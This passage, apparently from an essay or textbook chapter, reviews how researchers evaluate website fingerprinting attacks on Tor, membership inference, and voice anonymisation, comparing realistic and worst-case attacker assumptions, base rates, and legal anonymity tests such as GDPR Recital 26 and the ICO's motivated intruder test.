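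The software may also fail to do what the proof assumes. In the HTTP/2 benchmark, the browser could request data from the server in small, regular portions, but the operating systems still controlled when packets left. This only approximated Tamaraw's constant rate, so Tamaraw's proof didn't apply. On Udemy, the best attacker had a Macro-F1 of 0.88 against it.

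## Can the assumed attacker be too strong?

A guarantee against unlimited computing power covers attackers who will never exist, and some researchers think that ordinary tests also assume too much. They object that the attacker in the test may have powers that no real attacker has, that mistakes in the experiment may help her, and that protecting everyone against the worst case may burden users more than it is worth. Only the first objection is a reason to assume a weaker attacker. A mistake is a reason to repeat the experiment, and a heavy burden on users may be a reason to accept some risk.

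### What fingerprinting tests take for granted

Marc Juarez, who later helped design WTF-PAD, made the best-known case against assuming that attackers have unrealistic powers. His 2014 paper with Afroz and colleagues, *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, lists the assumptions behind earlier tests. The victim uses the same browser version as the attacker, on a similar connection. She opens one page at a time, from a small set that the attacker knows, soon after the attacker collected the training data. The attacker can also tell where each page load begins and ends.

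The researchers trained classifiers on visits to 100 popular home pages, then changed one condition at a time for the test visits. These are the accuracies of the classifier that usually did best:

| Training condition | Test condition | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, changed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page at a time | Second page loading in the background | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| Tor Browser 3.5.2.1 | Tor Browser 2.4.7 | 79.6% | 6.5% |
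| Tor Browser 3.5 | Tor Browser 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Connection in Leuven | Connection in New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Connection in Singapore | Connection in New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

In the first row, the attacker got credit for naming either of the two pages. Accuracy also fell with age, dropping below 50% in less than ten days.

These drops occur when an attacker trains under one condition and meets another. Like the static attacker who trains on undefended data, she can fix this by training on the conditions she expects. Pan and colleagues trained on traffic from people with two sites open, and their attack still identified most of the sites. An attacker who runs a guard relay may not need this training. Tor Browser uses a separate circuit, or path through the network, for each site, and Shadbeh and colleagues point out that the guard can use the circuit numbers to separate the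 tabs.

Newer classifiers also seem to lose accuracy more slowly after training. *Beyond a Single Perspective* trained 11 attacks on traffic from a single day and tested them on visits spread over the following 16 months. The best, Robust Fingerprinting (RF), was still 69.1% accurate, and the worst was 37.1% accurate.

Juarez and his co-authors had anticipated retraining, and they objected to the amount of work it takes. An attacker who covers $n$ pages in $m$ versions, with $i$ visits to each, has to load $n \times m \times i$ pages. For 100 pages, five versions and 40 visits, that is 20,000 page loads, and she would have to repeat them whenever the data became outdated. They concluded that watching everybody was mostly infeasible with the attacks of the time. They made exceptions for a distinctive site that rarely changes and for a victim whose habits the attacker already knows.

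### Tests on real Tor traffic

*Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first paper to test an attack on labelled traffic from real Tor users. A guard relay can't see which site a user visits, but the exit relay, the last of the three relays, sees the domain name. An attacker can therefore run an exit relay to collect real, labelled traffic, train a classifier on it, and use that classifier at a guard relay.

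The researchers did this for a week in July 2020 and saw 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites. To protect users, they replaced the site names with codes, kept no traces, and did most of their testing at the exit, where users are anonymous. The attack was more than 95% accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but less than 80% with 25 sites and about 60% with 100. For a sample of sites that included less popular ones, average precision (which summarises precision across all levels of recall) barely reached 0.1.

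In a second test, the researchers monitored sets of five sites. On the set that was easiest to identify, a classifier trained the usual way, on scripted visits, had an average precision of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for one trained on real traffic. Lantern summarises a similar result from *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), in which attacks trained on scripted browsing scored almost 99% on more scripted browsing but below 10% on human browsing.

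For *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024), Jansen, Wails and Johnson then collected a dataset that other researchers can use. It covers 13.9 million circuits over 13 weeks in 2023. The median circuit carried only 25 cells, enough for about 10 kilobytes, so most circuits probably didn't carry a full web page. About 80% of the 1.14 million domains appeared only once. The researchers also surveyed 28 earlier datasets and found the same faults in all of them: they contained only web traffic, used simple scripts in place of users, covered mostly popular pages, and had no information about how often people visit each site.

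The 2026 "reality check" by Shadbeh and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion. They argue that training at the exit puts attackers at a disadvantage they can avoid. An attacker there sees only the domain, so every page on a site gets the same label, and some sites had as few as ten training traces. Packets also change their timing and order between exit and guard. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) cites one study that estimates the resulting loss of accuracy at 5% to 18%, and another that estimates it at 17% in the median case and 93% in the worst case.

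Shadbeh and colleagues instead let the attacker load the monitored pages herself, label each page exactly, and use real traffic at a guard only as the background. In their main test, the attacker trained on page loads from Australia and was tested on page loads from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting (DF) had an F1 score of 0.939 when 9% of visits were to monitored pages. It still scored 0.920 without the circuit numbers, which an internet provider can't see.

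Two newer attacks, RF and Holmes, scored only 0.046 and 0.009, although both scored above 0.95 when the training data included page loads from both countries. RF counts packets in slots of about 44 milliseconds, and the round trip to the guard took about 150 milliseconds longer from Australia than from Canada, so packets landed in the wrong slots. DF ignores timing, so the delay hardly affected it. The strongest classifier in a laboratory can therefore be nearly useless to an attacker who trains it on a network unlike the target's.

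The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both of their claims could be true. Cherubin and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to succeed against more than a few websites when any page on a site counts as a visit. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that an attacker can recognise about 100 particular pages if she has trained on them.

Neither side has tested an attacker who watches from a guard while real people visit monitored pages, because researchers can't learn which pages those people visited without breaking their anonymity. Both scripted the visits to monitored pages. Shadbeh and colleagues accept that scripts don't interrupt a page load or open tabs unpredictably, but argue that success against clean page loads is enough to show that Tor needs stronger defences. The result that Lantern summarises suggests the difference between scripted and real visits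 could be large.

These studies also provide little evidence about defences. Cherubin and colleagues explain that Tor would have to deploy a defence before anyone could collect real traffic protected by it.

### Membership inference against models that generalise well

There is a similar debate about membership inference. In *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) reviewed published attacks and found that most reported high success only against overfitted models, which do much better on their training data than on new data. One early attack was 93.5% accurate against a model that classified 65% of new records correctly, but 51.7% accurate, barely better than guessing, against a model that classified more than 90% correctly.

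They then tested models that generalise well against attackers who could see only the models' confidence scores. The models resisted these attacks under every common training method they used. Knowing which records made up a large part of the training data helped attackers against overfitted models but not against these. Deep networks were no more vulnerable than shallow ones.

This is good evidence that the average person in a well-trained model's data faces little risk from such attacks, but weak evidence about the most exposed person. The researchers measured average accuracy, and an attacker could reach 51.7% by identifying 3.4% of members with certainty and nobody else. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, an undefended image classifier that was 94.1% accurate on new images revealed every mislabelled canary. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos themselves mention that some records can stay vulnerable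 in a model that generalises well.

### Mistakes that help the attacker

A test can also overstate an attack's strength because the data contain clues that a real attacker would never see. Simulated timing can add such clues, and it probably inflated Tik-Tok's score against Walkie-Talkie. Simulation can mislead in other ways, as the gap between TrafficSliver's simulated and recorded traffic showed. A tester who can't run a defence live can at least round the timestamps, as the 2023 re-test did.

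Near-duplicates in the training and test data can also make the assumed attacker too strong. Juarez and colleagues visited Google's German home page 40 times around Valentine's Day 2014. The traces fell into two groups by size because some visits loaded a holiday drawing. If visits from the same hour land in both parts of the data, a classifier can learn to recognise the drawing, which will be gone the next day. To avoid this, the researchers collected their visits in batches, hours apart, and never split a batch between training and testing. The same precaution makes sense for voice recordings from one session or several photos of one scene.

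The browser script that Shadbeh and colleagues used closed the browser ten seconds after a page had loaded, which could send a last burst of packets. Every monitored visit came from a script and nearly every unmonitored one from a person, so a classifier could avoid false alarms by detecting the script. The researchers therefore cut these endings and any idle time at the start from all traces, and capped their length. Some subtler difference between scripts and people may remain and make the precision look better than it is.

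Testers sometimes tune the attack on the test data. In several of their experiments, Shadbeh and colleagues chose the decision threshold by trying many values on the evaluation traces, but a real attacker has to fix it beforehand. Tuning a single threshold this way gives the attacker only a small advantage when there are thousands of traces. Choosing among many network designs on the test data would be a more serious mistake. In their test of ageing, Shadbeh and colleagues did fix the threshold beforehand, and RF's F1 score fell from 0.972 to 0.907 after two months and 0.754 after six.

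The most common mistake is to ignore how rare the target is. Juarez and colleagues tested an attacker who monitors four pages, catches 80% of visits to them and raises a false alarm on 2.6% of other visits. If users chose evenly among 30,000 pages, only 0.4% of her alarms would be correct. The researchers then used browsing logs from paid volunteers, in which popular home pages like these made up 3.5% of visits, and the figure rose to 53%. For less popular pages, with 0.5% of visits, their formula gives about 13%. (The paper prints 0.13%, apparently a slip.)

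The 2026 result also looks weaker at a lower base rate. Shadbeh and colleagues mainly assume ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one. But they also estimate that at most one visit in 10,000 goes to any of the monitored pages, to argue that real users in the background traffic would hardly ever have visited them. At that rate, and with the same error rates, only 2% to 3% of the attacker's alarms would be correct if she watched everyone. Raising the threshold and accepting more misses would help, but probably not enough to make a single alarm convincing.

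But a low base rate is not dependable protection. The base rate is much higher for someone the attacker already suspects. The attacker may also be able to check whether her alarms are false. Cherubin and colleagues cite work by Tobias Pulls and Rasmus Dahlberg on sources that can reveal whether anybody visited a site at a given time, such as the address lookups that exit relays make. If nobody did, the alarm was false. This check should work best for rarely visited sites, which are the ones a low base rate is supposed to protect.

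Labelling mistakes in the training data can also hurt the attacker. In the 2026 test, the attacker's recall never reached 75% on six of the monitored pages, however many training traces it had. Shadbeh and colleagues suspect that real users had visited some of these pages, and those visits would have been labelled "unmonitored" in the training data.

### What the law asks

A defence against the worst case can add a lot of traffic. Tamaraw more than doubled the traffic in the 2026 tests of ephemeral defences, and that would burden everybody on the network, including people no one wants to watch. Cherubin and colleagues suggest that simpler defences may be enough in practice, since only some sites are easy to recognise, and that defences could treat sites differently.

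Data protection law also does not assume the worst case. Under Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether data count as anonymous depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, either by the organisation holding the data or by somebody else. Relevant factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments.

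The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in its current guidance on anonymisation, published in 2025, recommends a test that involves imagining a "motivated intruder". This is a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge, wants to identify someone, and will search the internet, consult public records and ask questions. The standard version of the test does not assume that the intruder has specialist skills, such as hacking, or will commit a crime.

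Both tests could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether data count as personal would depend on the means available to the particular organisation holding them. Anyone relying on either test should check the text in force.

The motivated intruder is weaker than the attacker in most of the tests described so far, but she can still adapt. If a voice anonymiser and a speaker recognition model are both free to download, running the anonymiser on the model's training data takes few resources and is legal. Recital 26 also mentions technological developments, so an organisation that publishes recordings permanently has a legal reason to consider future classifiers. The motivated intruder is also a poor model of the attacker faced by someone whose government controls their internet provider.

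### Strength and access

People who favour strong tests reply that the critics confuse assumptions about how good the attacker's classifier is with assumptions about what data she can get. The data depends on where she can listen, what she can train on and what else she knows about the victim. Once researchers publish an attack, anybody can run it, so a defender has little reason to hope that a real attacker will use a worse one. But publishing an attack doesn't give anyone the access needed to collect the data, such as a position inside an internet provider, so that access may not spread at all.

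If $K$ stands for the attacker's access and $\mathcal{H}(K)$ for the classifiers she can build with it, a tester should measure

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}(K)} A(h, D).$$

She may choose a modest $K$ if she can justify it, but then has to find the best attack that $K$ allows.

The reply is mostly right. But the best classifier depends on the attacker's access, as RF's failure between Australia and Canada shows, so a tester has to repeat the search for every level of access. An attacker who copies an attack's code also doesn't get its training data, which go stale. An attacker with few resources may therefore have a poor classifier despite having excellent software.

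Access can be easier to get than it sounds. Shadbeh and colleagues ran their guard on one rented server with a 100 megabit per second connection, and more than 30,000 users' connections passed through it each day. They had first kept the relay running for over a year, so this took more time than money. A data breach can also remove limits on access, and an observer who records traffic today can attack it later.

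### Stating the attacker

*The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) shows a practical way to keep the assumptions separate. It describes each attacker by her *objective* (what she wants to learn), her *opportunity* (what she gets to observe) and her *resources* (the data, tools and knowledge she can use). The scheme comes from a 2024 paper on medical speech.

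The attacker's objective in the study is to single somebody out, which means finding a rule that fits exactly one person in the dataset, without needing that person's name. Her opportunity is a set of anonymised recordings, sometimes with information about where each speaker lives. Her resources are a speaker recognition model, trained either on ordinary speech (the ignorant attacker) or on speech from the same anonymiser (the semi-informed attacker).

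The voices were real, but the researchers invented the addresses, using census figures for Rutland, a small English county. Some success is due to chance. If $n$ candidates remain and the attacker sets her threshold so that one match is expected, random matching isolates exactly one person with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which is about 37% for large $n$. These are the results for one short recording per speaker and 12,800 speakers:

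| Attacker | Information about the speaker's home | Average candidates left | Chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | None | 12,800 | 36.8% | 34.3% |
| Ignorant | Small census area, lives alone | 24 | 37.8% | 39.5% |
| Semi-informed | None | 12,800 | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Semi-informed | Small census area, lives alone | 24 | 37.8% | 71.8% |

The better classifier alone beat chance by 1.2 percentage points, and the extra information alone by 1.7, but together they beat it by 34. A test with the retrained attacker and no side information, which is how the VoicePrivacy Challenge measures privacy, would have found almost no risk here. Such a test can give the attacker too little information even when critics think her classifier is too strong.

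The figures don't estimate the risk to any real group, because invented addresses have no connection with accents or background noise. Real addresses might give the attacker more clues. Thiombiano and colleagues also found that the risk rose when the attacker knew the location of only 10% of speakers.

They don't call either attacker realistic or worst-case, but their scheme makes it easy to set out two such cases. For a website fingerprinting defence, a tester might write:

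| | Realistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find visits to 100 sensitive pages among thousands of users | Confirm that one suspect visited one page |
| Opportunity | Runs one guard relay | Sees all of the suspect's traffic |
| Resources | Month-old training data from another network, every published attack | Fresh training data from the suspect's own network, every published attack |

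Both attackers can use every published attack, because this is the most dangerous assumption for a defender to relax. The tester reports the highest score in each column, along with the base rate she assumed.

The gap between the columns can be informative. Tor can now split a user's traffic between two guards, a feature called Conflux that its developers added for speed. In tests by Shadbeh and colleagues, an attacker running one of those guards recognised 52% of monitored visits, with false alarms held to 0.5%. When the researchers delayed traffic to the competing guards by 128 milliseconds, so that Tor preferred the attacker's guard, she recognised 88%. The user's internet provider sees both routes, so splitting gives no protection against the provider. A single figure for Conflux would therefore mislead either users worried about a malicious relay or users worried about their provider.
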